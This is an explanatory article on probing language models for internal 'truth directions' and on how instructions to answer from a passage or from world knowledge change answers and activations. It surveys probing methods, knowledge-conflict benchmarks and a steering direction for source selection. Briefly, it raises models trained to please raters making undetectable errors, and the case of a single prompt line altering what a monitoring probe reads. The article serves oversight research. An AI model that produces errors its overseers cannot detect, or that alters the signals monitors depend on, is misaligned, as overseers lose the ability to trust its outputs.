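# Instructions to answer from a passage or from world knowledge, and what they do to a language model's internal representation of truth

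## Truth directions, and what "true" means when a passage contradicts the model

A large language model can answer a factual question using its own knowledge, text in the prompt, such as a search result or a pasted document, or both. Its own knowledge is what it learned in training and can state when the prompt contains only the question. The two sources usually agree. When they conflict, the prompt writer can add a source instruction, which tells the model to answer from the passage or from its own knowledge. The instruction often changes the answer, and its wording varies widely across real prompts.

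Researchers have found that, in many language models, a very simple classifier can tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. An instruction about which source to answer from might therefore change how the model internally distinguishes true from false, as well as changing its answer.

People who cannot check a model's answers hope to use its activations to find out what it represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard motivation, which is that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Reading the model's activations is less useful as a check if one line in the prompt can change the result.

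### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

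$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. The attention part moves information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP part (a small neural network) works on each token separately. Because layers add to the stream and don't replace it, information written early stays available until some later layer cancels it.

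In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model often used in this research, the stream holds 4,096 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers. Researchers call these numbers activations and usually take them at the last token of a statement. Each token can receive information only from itself and the tokens before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole statement.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked it to answer TRUE or FALSE. They then reran the prompt, each time replacing the activations at one position and layer with those from a matching prompt about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the statement's last word or full stop pushed the model towards TRUE, which is direct evidence that these positions are a sensible place to look for a representation of truth.

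### Three ways to find a truth direction

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the total measures how far along it an activation lies. If activations for true statements lie further along than those for false ones, that direction is called a truth direction.

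The simplest recipe is a subtraction. Marks and Tegmark collected plain statements with known labels, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). They averaged the activations of the true ones, averaged those of the false ones, and took the difference of means:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Logistic regression uses the same labelled activations but searches for the weights that best predict the labels. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, the probability that a statement is true is

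$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde{h})$$

Here $\tilde{h}$ is the activation minus the training average, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ is the truth direction at that layer.

A model's truth direction depends somewhat on how it is fitted. The two recipes can classify about equally well and still give different directions. Logistic regression optimises only separation, so it tilts away from any other feature that happens to overlap with truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark tested which direction the model's output depends on by adding each one to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means from city statements scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13. In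 the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

Both recipes need labels, which is awkward if the point is to check answers that nobody can label. Burns and colleagues designed contrast-consistent search to do without them. Each yes-no question becomes a pair of texts, $x^{+}$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^{-}$ with the answer "No". Exactly one of the pair is true. The method first subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word. It then looks for a probe $p$ that minimises, averaged over all pairs,

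$$\big[\,p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^{+}),\, p(x^{-})\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, but the second term penalises it. The total loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

But 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01, so the method finds an axis but doesn't determine which end is "true". A more serious problem for this subject is that the formula doesn't refer to truth. Any property that holds for exactly one text in each pair will satisfy it, including "agrees with the passage in the prompt".

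Burns and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.2% for the method over five models, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. They also ran an early test of whether a misleading prompt can change a model's output without changing its internal signal, by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and the prefix neither contradicted the fact in question nor specified which source to use.

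### How much a truth direction can bear

A probe might learn to separate true statements from false ones with little contribution from the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, while all four kinds reached 1.0 on the trained model. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.

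The wording of the statements could also give the label away. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes with classifiers that use only the words, and on most truth datasets these classifiers do little better than chance. In one test of transfer from statements about cities to negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, classifying by words alone gave an accuracy of 0.50, while Marks and Tegmark's probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama-2.

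The signal is real but less consistent than the phrase "truth direction" suggests. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was near 0, meaning the probes ranked nearly every false negation above the true ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked. The early-layer probes had presumably picked up something like "these two names belong together", which correlates with truth only in statements without a "not".

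How well truth probes work also depends on the model's capability. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, reports that a single axis falls further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model cannot produce increases. Experiments on contradicting passages therefore work best with facts the model knows well.

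Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode, so intervention tests such as Marks and Tegmark's give stronger evidence that the model uses it.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to suggest one way that learning to predict text could produce such a signal. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements in the training text, then registering whether the text so far is true helps a model predict what comes next. If something like this holds in full-sized models, a false passage is a cue that more falsehood may follow, which gives some reason to expect it to disturb the signal.

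### Contradicting passages

Researchers studying conflicts between a passage and a model's memory need passages that are wrong in a controlled way. The standard technique comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). It starts with a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer. If the answer is a named entity of a recognised type (a person, date, number, organisation or location), software replaces every occurrence of it in the passage with another entity. For example, a passage in which the United States declares war on Germany in April 1917 becomes one in which it declares war on Taiwan, and the correct answer according to the passage changes from Germany to Taiwan.

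The choice of replacement affects how fluent the passage is. When the replacement was a random entity of the same type from the dataset, human graders found the passages fluent 84% of the time, against 98% for the originals. When it was of a different type (the United Nations guarding the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter), the figure fell to 16%, and a model might reasonably treat such a text as nonsense. Longpre and colleagues also counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. Some such filter is essential, because a passage cannot contradict knowledge that the model lacks.

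Capital cities suit the purpose well. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) uses prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is London", where Warsaw is the memorised answer and London is the answer in the prompt. Capitals also rarely change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) separates static facts from those that vary over time or with viewpoint. When a fact varies over time, a passage that contradicts the model may simply be more up to date.

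### Paris, London and Rome

Suppose a prompt contains the passage "The capital of France is London", and the model must judge three statements: that the capital is Paris, that it is London, and that it is Rome. At least three labels could be called "true" here. World truth is whether the statement is actually true. Passage truth is whether it is true according to the passage. The prescribed answer is the verdict that the instruction calls for, whether or not the model gives it.

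| The capital of France is… | World truth | Passage truth | Prescribed answer: "answer from the passage" | Prescribed answer: "answer from your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | true | false | false | true |
| London | false | true | true | false |
| Rome | false | false | false | false |

The world-truth and passage-truth columns don't depend on the instruction. The prescribed answer matches passage truth when the instruction is to answer from the passage, and world truth when it is to answer from world knowledge. An experimenter who uses only one instruction therefore can't distinguish a probe for the prescribed answer from a probe for the kind of truth it matches, because their labels are identical.

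Rome is there for a similar reason. On Paris and London alone, world truth and passage truth are exact opposites, so a probe that reads passage truth looks just like a world-truth probe with its sign flipped. Rome is false on both counts and breaks the tie. (It isn't a perfect control, since the passage mentions London and never mentions Rome.)

Other researchers have drawn similar distinctions. Marks and Tegmark use "truth" only for factual truth, which they distinguish from compliance. If a model is told to answer incorrectly and says that Paris is in Egypt, it has complied, but its statement is still false. Bao and colleagues separate agreement with world knowledge from agreement with a supplied text, and point out that following a false text counts as success only by the second standard. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the true answer and the prescribed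 answer can differ. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and reversed to a rival. The two answers are always the same with allies, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either one.

### What an instruction might change

Now keep the passage in the prompt and change only the instruction. Take some truth direction that researchers fitted in advance, and suppose that under "answer from your own knowledge" the Paris statement scores 3 on it while London and Rome score −2 each. (These numbers are invented.) Switching to "answer from the passage" could do any of the following:

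- **It changes only which answer the model gives.** The model now answers London, but the scores stay at 3, −2 and −2. Some other part of the computation selects the source, and anyone reading the truth direction would still learn that Paris is the capital.
- **It changes how statements score on the same direction.** London might rise to 3 and Paris fall to −2, in which case the direction now tracks the passage or the prescribed answer. A milder version is possible too, with Paris sliding from 3 to 1 and staying on top.
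- **It changes which direction separates true from false.** The activations for Paris still differ from those for London and Rome, but along another axis. The old direction might give all three nearly the same score, while a probe trained afresh under the new instruction would sort them without error.

A monitor with a fixed probe could raise the same alarm in the last two cases, even though in one of them the information about world truth is intact but lies along a different direction. Distinguishing the cases requires comparing the original probe with a newly fitted one. Both can occur together, since a direction can turn a little while scores along the old one also shift.

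Both kinds of change are plausible. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle between a model's truth directions with and without a passage, and found that the angle was larger when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge than when it agreed. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the direction that a probe finds. The first experiment varies the passage and the second adds an instruction without a passage, so neither shows what happens when the contradicting passage stays the same and only the instruction about which source to use changes.

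## The prompts, and how far models obey them

Researchers have worded source instructions in very different ways, and models often don't give the answer that an instruction calls for. Both problems affect what a probe experiment can show by changing only the instruction.

### The templates

*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared a plain prompt with several that encourage a model to answer from the passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used one prompt that restricts the model to the passage and another that tells it to ignore the passage. The table shows their wordings applied to the passage about France, without the multiple-choice options.

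| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | The capital of France is London. Q: What is the capital of France? A: |
| Attributed | The capital of France is London. Q: What is the capital of France based on the given text? A: |
| Instructed | Instruction: read the given information and answer the corresponding question. (The plain prompt follows.) |
| Opinion | Bob said, "The capital of France is London." Q: What is the capital of France in Bob's opinion? A: |
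| Passage only | You are a question-answering system that… answers questions based only on the given context. |
| Own knowledge | You should ignore everything given to you and only answer… based on your own belief. |

The plain prompt doesn't name a source, which leaves unclear whether the question is about France or about the text. The "instructed" prompt doesn't really name one either, since it only tells the model to read before answering. Zhou and colleagues found this instruction with software that generated candidates using a language model and kept the one that scored best on a development set.

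The opinion prompt rests on an argument about reading. A model can answer a factual question from memory, but it has to look at Bob's words to find out what Bob thinks. (This also changes the proposition that the model is judging, which a later section takes up.)

### Getting a model to follow the passage

In 2023 the usual worry was that models would ignore the text they were given. Zhou and colleagues took passages from Natural Questions, a dataset of search-engine questions paired with Wikipedia text, and altered them using Longpre and colleagues' entity swap. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a passage. For text-davinci-003, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, this left 2,773 questions.

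They then counted how often the model's output contained the original answer ($p_o$) and how often it contained the substitute ($p_s$). The memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

A model that always follows the passage scores 0. These are the results for text-davinci-003 with no worked examples in the prompt, in percent:

| Prompt | Passage's answer ($p_s$) | Remembered answer ($p_o$) | Memorization ratio |
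|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59.0 | 32.1 | 35.2 |
| Attributed | 71.9 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| Instructed | 74.2 | 16.0 | 17.7 |
| Opinion | 79.4 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Opinion plus instruction | 79.1 | 7.9 | 9.1 |

Adding "based on the given text" more than halved the ratio, and the opinion prompt lowered it further. In one example, the altered passage named Bosco as the performer at the 2017 Super Bowl half-time show. The model answered "Lady Gaga" under the plain, attributed and instructed prompts, and "Bosco" only when the prompt presented the passage as something Bob had said.

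Worked examples had a larger effect than wording. Zhou and colleagues put up to 16 solved questions before the real one. When the passages in those examples were also counterfactual, the ratio fell to 7.0% with the plain prompt and to 3.0% with the opinion prompt plus instruction. Ordinary factual examples raised the plain prompt's ratio to 53.3%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this increase to the dataset's questions, most of which concern world facts, so that ordinary examples suggest the model can answer without reading the passage.

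The ratio leaves out answers that match neither the passage nor the model's memory. These made up at least 9% of all answers under the plain prompt and at least 13% under the opinion prompt plus instruction, so the better prompt replaced some remembered answers with answers that matched neither source.

In the same experiments, larger OpenAI models had higher memorization ratios than smaller ones on the full set of questions, because they had memorised more answers. They had lower ratios among questions that each model could answer unaided, so the comparison depends on checking what each model knows.

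Smaller open models gave less consistent results. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Llama-2-7B-chat's ratio fell from 44.6% with the plain prompt to 16.4% with the opinion prompt. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, gave the same model a multiple-choice version and measured the probability of each option letter. The passage's answer and the remembered one were almost equally probable under both instruction and opinion prompts. The model may have been poor at matching answers to letters, but the difference between the two tests is still a reason not to treat any one obedience rate as a fixed property of a model.

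### Getting a model to ignore the passage

Sun and colleagues tested the opposite request. They started from questions with more than one acceptable answer, asked the model whether each answer was correct, and kept the questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. For example, a model might believe that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing. It then had to choose among four options, with one of three kinds of passage in the prompt:

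- a passage that agreed with its belief;
- a plausible contradicting passage, which was a real text supporting the other acceptable answer (in this case, that many residents work in fields such as IT, medicine and engineering);
- an implausible contradicting passage, which GPT-4o had rewritten to clash with common knowledge or logic. One sample rewrite has the US Navy adopting a torpedo in 1752.

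When told to ignore everything and answer from its own belief, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose its own answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradicting passage, and 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. The model could therefore set a contradicting passage aside, but it mostly did so when the passage was implausible.

The 33.7% may include cases where a model disobeyed the instruction without saying anything false, because the plausible passages support answers that are themselves acceptable. Some of the "beliefs" may also have been weak, since the belief check relied on yes-no questions, which models tend to answer by agreeing. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the question in different words only reduces this problem. Another drawback for a truth probe is that world truth doesn't clearly favour either answer on these items.

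Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, came closer to the experiment this subject needs by keeping a false sentence and a question fixed and changing only the instruction. One version told the model to answer "based ONLY on the following document" and to use no prior knowledge. The other warned that the document might contain errors and added, "Use your own knowledge, not the document." The test covered 100 questions, mostly about facts such as who directed a film.

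When told to answer from the document, all five models did so essentially every time. When told to answer from world knowledge, GPT-5.5 still gave the document's answer 6.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Llama and DeepSeek, the two models whose weights outside researchers can download and probe, followed this instruction far less often than the others.

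These percentages appear to leave out answers that matched neither source. A separate breakdown, by how well known each fact is, seems to count every question and implies about 41% for Llama and 63% for DeepSeek. It also implies that about half of Gemini's answers under the second instruction matched neither source. Jeripity Venkata didn't restrict the test to facts that the models knew. On the study's larger set of 450 questions, the models answered 40% to 62% correctly without a document, so they probably failed to "use your own knowledge" in some cases because they didn't know the answer.

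In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) did separate known from unknown facts, using questions about news events from before the models' training cutoffs. Their false passages were fluent, news-style texts built around a planted wrong answer. The next table shows how often each model gave the planted answer under three prompts, counting only questions it had answered correctly without a passage.

| Model | Use both sources; in a conflict, give the answer you believe | Check the passage, but treat it as the primary basis | Your own knowledge takes precedence; the passage may be deliberately misleading |
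|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |

Even the first prompt tells the model to trust its own belief when it conflicts with the passage, but three of the five models still gave the planted answer most of the time. The third prompt states this priority explicitly and adds a warning. It lowered the rate of planted answers for every model, but none came close to zero. The prompts differ in several ways at once, so Lai and Huang's comparison can't show which differences caused the drop.

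They also followed individual answers across the prompts. GPT-5.1 answered 552 questions correctly under the first prompt but gave the planted answer under the second. The third prompt brought back the correct answer on 546 of them. Across the five models, the recovery rate ranged from 82.5% to 98.9%. Following the passage clearly hadn't erased anything, as expected, since a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. But each prompt is a separate run, so the recovery doesn't show whether the correct answer was present in the activations while the model was giving the wrong one.

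### Which instruction is harder to obey

For recent commercial models, ignoring the passage is harder, and much of the reason is that following it is what they do anyway. When Jeripity Venkata supplied just the false sentence and the question, with no source instruction, Claude gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 97.6%. An instruction to use the passage asks these models for almost no change. Text-davinci-003 was different, since its plain-prompt answers often came from memory, although Zhou and colleagues' altered Wikipedia passages also gave it more clues that something was wrong. (The Super Bowl passage still mentioned Lady Gaga's album *Joanne*.)

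The asymmetry isn't universal, because the difficulty depends on the passage as well as the instruction. Sun and colleagues tested both instructions on five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. With plausible contradicting passages, three of the five were more accurate under "passage only" than under "own knowledge", and the gap was widest for Qwen2.5-14B, at 70.2% against 25.7%. With implausible passages, four of the five were more accurate under "own knowledge". Under "passage only", GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its own knowledge.

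In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) argue that models tend to follow a believable text over their own memory because a model that reads a passage first tends to repeat it. They gave two models wrong context on questions that the models could answer unaided, and allowed them to use their own knowledge. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. When the models first wrote short notes on what they knew, and then answered with those notes in view, accuracy rose to 67.0% and 32.2%. Llama's 32.2% shows that a model may not use its knowledge even after writing it down.

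Longer and better-argued passages make this worse. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating it. The longer version raised the probability of the passage's answer in all 31 models tested, by a median of 0.19. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation supporting the contradicting answer, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy under the "own knowledge" instruction fell from 25.7% to 4.1%.

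Models are less likely to follow a document over their own knowledge when the question is about a well-known subject. In Jeripity Venkata's test, DeepSeek V3 was told not to use the document but still gave the document's answer on 76.5% of the questions about obscure subjects and 39.4% of those about famous ones.

*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) points out that developers train models to reject claims the models consider false, which works against an instruction like "Answer based on the context". The effect of that instruction varies widely with its phrasing and across models.

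More forceful wording doesn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues tried three strengths on Mistral-7B, from "Try to answer" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Under "own knowledge", accuracy with a plausible contradicting passage rose from 18.5% with the weakest wording to 23.1% with the strongest. But accuracy with an agreeing passage also rose, from 47.9% to 55.1%, so the contradicting passage still lowered accuracy by about as much. OLMo2-7B became much less accurate overall under the strong wording.

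### Why the answers can't settle the question

If a model answers London under "passage only" and Paris under "own knowledge", it has obeyed both instructions. But we would equally expect the same answers if the truth direction stayed fixed, if the scores shifted along it, or if the direction itself turned.

Some prompts also comment on the passage's accuracy while telling the model which source to use. "It may contain errors" does this, unlike "Ignore everything given to you", and Lai and Huang's third prompt tells the model that a passage contradicting its knowledge is likely wrong. After reading such a warning, a model might reasonably treat the London statement as less credible. If a truth probe then responds differently, the warning alone could be the cause, rather than the choice of source. A clean experiment needs instructions that don't comment on the passage's accuracy, or a separate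 condition that adds only the warning.

Disobedience is the more practical problem, because it can hide an effect completely. With plausible contradicting passages, Qwen2.5-14B gave its own answer on 25.7% of questions under "own knowledge". Under "passage only" it gave the passage's answer on 70.2%, so it can have given its own on at most 29.8%. If a probe detected only which answer the model was about to give, its output would flip on every question where the model obeyed both instructions. But averaged over all the questions, the probe would favour the model's own answer about equally often under either instruction, and an experimenter could easily conclude that the instruction doesn't affect the signal.

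The obvious remedy is to keep only the questions on which the model gives the remembered answer without a passage, the passage's answer under "passage only" and the remembered answer again under "own knowledge". The experimenter also has to exclude refusals to answer, which are common. A refusal gives neither source's answer, so it can't count as obedience to either instruction in a true-or-false comparison. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a false passage without telling them which source to use, and the models switched to the passage's answer on 75.4% of the questions they could otherwise answer. An instruction to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain reduced errors from misleading text, but mainly because the models abstained more often.

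For Qwen2.5-14B, filtering this strictly would keep at most about a quarter of the questions with plausible passages. It would probably also favour famous facts, where models can most easily answer from world knowledge despite the passage, so any result might not extend to facts the model has learned less firmly. Fine-tuning a model to obey both instructions would keep more of the questions, but it would mean studying an altered model.

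## How a model selects between passage and memory

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned models to follow both source instructions, then checked whether their findings held in models they had not fine-tuned. They traced the effect of a source instruction to a few middle layers. In one of those layers they found a source-selection direction in activation space, whose value determines whether the model answers from the passage or from its own knowledge.

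### Memory heads and context heads

Earlier work had shown where the two competing answers come from. The attention part of each layer has many heads, which work in parallel, each moving its own information between tokens. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied these heads in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, using prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?"

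Researchers stopped the last token in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads, from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. Blocking the question lowered the probability of the model's answer mainly in the early and middle layers, while blocking the passage had its effect in later layers. When the model answered from memory, hiding the word "Rome" made the remembered answer more likely, and hiding the word "France" in the passage made it less likely.

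Jin and colleagues concluded that two groups of attention heads compete in the later layers. Memory heads retrieve the remembered answer, and context heads copy the answer from the passage. To test this, they set the output of selected heads to zero and asked eight models capital-city questions. On average, zeroing context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and zeroing memory heads raised the share of passage answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

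Prompting the models was much less effective. When a prompt told GPT-2 XL to use its memory, its share of answers from memory fell from 59.2% to 12.5%, and LLaMA2-7B's fell from 46.3% to 36.0%. Minder and colleagues needed models that follow such instructions, because models that don't are no use for studying how an instruction selects a source.

### Paired prompts and pair accuracy

Each test item is a pair of prompts with the same passage and question. In one item, the passage describes Tehran as the capital of Madagascar, and the model has to complete "Tehran, the capital of". The first prompt adds "Only consider the context in answering the query", so the correct answer is Madagascar. The second adds "Ignore the context in answering the query", so the correct answer is Iran. Neither instruction mentions the passage's accuracy, so the pair avoids the problem with warnings such as "it may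 contain errors".

The score counts an item only if the model gets both prompts right. For a set $S$ of question and passage pairs $(q, c)$,

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(q,c)\in S} \mathbb{1}[\text{passage's answer when told to use it}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{remembered answer when told to ignore it}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. A model that always follows the passage is right on half the prompts but has a pair accuracy of 0. If a model obeys each instruction 90% of the time, its pair accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on whether its mistakes fall on the same items.

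Minder and colleagues took most of their passages from a set that a language model had written to support false answers about 23 kinds of fact. They either fine-tuned the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples or put ten solved examples in its prompt. Pair accuracy on new questions of the same kind was about 90% with fine-tuning and 88% with solved examples. It was lower when the question needed an extra step of reasoning, especially when the model had only solved examples. Both versions did much worse on arithmetic, where a passage might state that 5 = 9 and the model had to work out (5 + 1)/2 on that basis.

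### Tracing the instruction through the layers

Minder and colleagues used activation patching to find where the instruction takes effect. This is the same kind of swap that Marks and Tegmark made between Chicago and Toronto. They copied activations from a run on a source prompt into a run on a target prompt. If the model then gives the source prompt's answer, the copied activations contain the information that made the two prompts' answers differ.

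They swapped only the outputs of the attention parts, and only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. Three kinds of swap separated the instruction from the two answers:

| What differs between the prompts | Source prompt and its answer | Target prompt and its answer |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Passage says London; ignore it; capital of France? Paris | Same passage and question; use the passage. London |
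| The remembered answer | Passage says London; ignore it; capital of France? Paris | Same passage; ignore it; capital of Italy? Rome |
| The passage's answer | Passage says London; use it; capital of France? London | Passage says Rome; use it; capital of France? Rome |

They also ran the first swap in reverse, from the "use" prompt into the "ignore" prompt. To see the model's developing prediction before its final layer, they used a technique that decodes an activation from the middle of the network into probabilities over words.

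In the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, swapping the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the answer in either direction. Those layers might already bring in the answer itself, or only the instruction, which later layers then use. When Minder and colleagues moved the "use the passage" activations into an "ignore the passage" run, the decoded probability of the passage's answer stayed low until after layer 24. This is consistent with the layers bringing in only the instruction, although a decoding technique can miss an answer stored in a form it doesn't detect.

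The timing is less distinct for the remembered answer. Transferring it required swapping the attention outputs of roughly layers 13 to 18, plus layer 24, and some of these layers also bring in the instruction. Swapping layers 15 and 16 alone wasn't enough. The order was clearer in an exploratory test, where Minder and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at the last token instead of just the attention outputs. Copying it after layer 16 switched the instruction. The remembered answer transferred mainly after layer 18 and fully only after layer 24, and the passage's answer transferred between layers 24 and 28.

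Layer 24 seems to be involved in both cases, since neither answer could be transferred effectively without it. Minder and colleagues suggest it loads one answer or the other depending on what the earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

### Reducing the instruction to one number

If the instruction is a choice between two options, the model could in principle store it as a position along one direction. Minder and colleagues looked for such a direction, a unit vector $u$ with 4,096 entries, in the residual stream after layer 16. For any activation $h$, $u^\top h$ measures how far $h$ lies along $u$, and $uu^\top h$ is the part of $h$ in that direction. The rest of $h$ is $(I - uu^\top)h$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

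They learned $u$ with a method called distributed alignment search. It takes two prompts that differ only in the instruction and moves just the part along $u$ from the source run to the target run:

$$\tilde{h}_{\text{target}} = (I - uu^\top)\,h_{\text{target}} + uu^\top h_{\text{source}}$$

Training then adjusts only $u$ to maximize the probability of the source prompt's answer. It uses only pairs on which the model obeyed both instructions.

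With $u$ in hand, they no longer needed a source prompt. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the position along $u$ by hand:

$$h' = (I - uu^\top)\,h + c\,u$$

with $c = +6$ to make the model answer from the passage and $c = -6$ to make it answer from memory.

An invented example in two dimensions shows what this does. Let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$.

- The position along $u$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the part along $u$ is $2u = (1.2, 1.6)$.
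- What remains after removing that part is $(2, 1) - (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$.
- For the passage, $h' = (0.8, -0.6) + 6u = (4.4, 4.2)$.
- For memory, $h' = (0.8, -0.6) - 6u = (-2.8, -5.4)$.

The remainder $(0.8, -0.6)$ is the same in both cases. In the real model, the intervention likewise leaves 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions unchanged at that layer, and the later layers compute the answer from the result.

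### How well it worked

In the fine-tuned instruct model, pair accuracy was 83% when Minder and colleagues steered with $u$ and gave no source instruction. The same model scored 95% on this test when the prompt contained the instruction. One number at one layer therefore did most of the work of the sentence it replaced. (A general message asking the model to answer "considering the provided context" stayed in every prompt, so the steering towards memory had to overcome a mild push the other way.)

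They then used the same $u$, without relearning it, in related models. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had not been trained on this task, and steering brought its pair accuracy to 73%, well above what it achieved when only told which source to use. The base model, which has had no training in following instructions, reached a steered pair accuracy higher than the fine-tuned model's 83% when the prompt contained ten solved examples.

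The method also had clear failures. Without examples, the steered base model scored 0%, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of instruction training. The same model did so well with examples that this failure is weak evidence about whether the direction is present. Steering had relatively little effect on a fine-tuned version of the base model, perhaps because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model used to learn $u$. Steering generally worked better when the model could copy its answer from the passage than when it had to reason from the passage, as in the arithmetic problems.

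Minder and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B. They found a separate direction in each, which also carried over from the fine-tuned model to the instruct and base versions. The settings that worked were −5 for the passage and 5 for memory in Mistral, and 150 for the passage and −100 for memory in Gemma. The signs are arbitrary, and the sizes can't be compared between models.

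They also measured where activations lie along $u$ without steering, when the prompt contained an ordinary instruction. The two instructions produced different values, and the gap was wider in versions of Llama that were better at the task. The correlation between gap size and pair accuracy was 0.908 for Llama and above 0.87 for Gemma and Mistral. These figures compare versions of a model, so they don't show that the value along $u$ predicts whether the model follows the instruction on individual questions.

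### Is one direction enough?

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that a single direction isn't enough. They studied the same three model families, but included questions where the passage agrees with the model's knowledge or supplies a missing piece of it. A single direction sets the two sources against each other, so it can't represent heavy reliance on both. When they sorted answers by how the two sources related, the groups' values along a single direction overlapped and averaged close to zero. Two directions, one for each source, accounted for essentially all the variation they measured.

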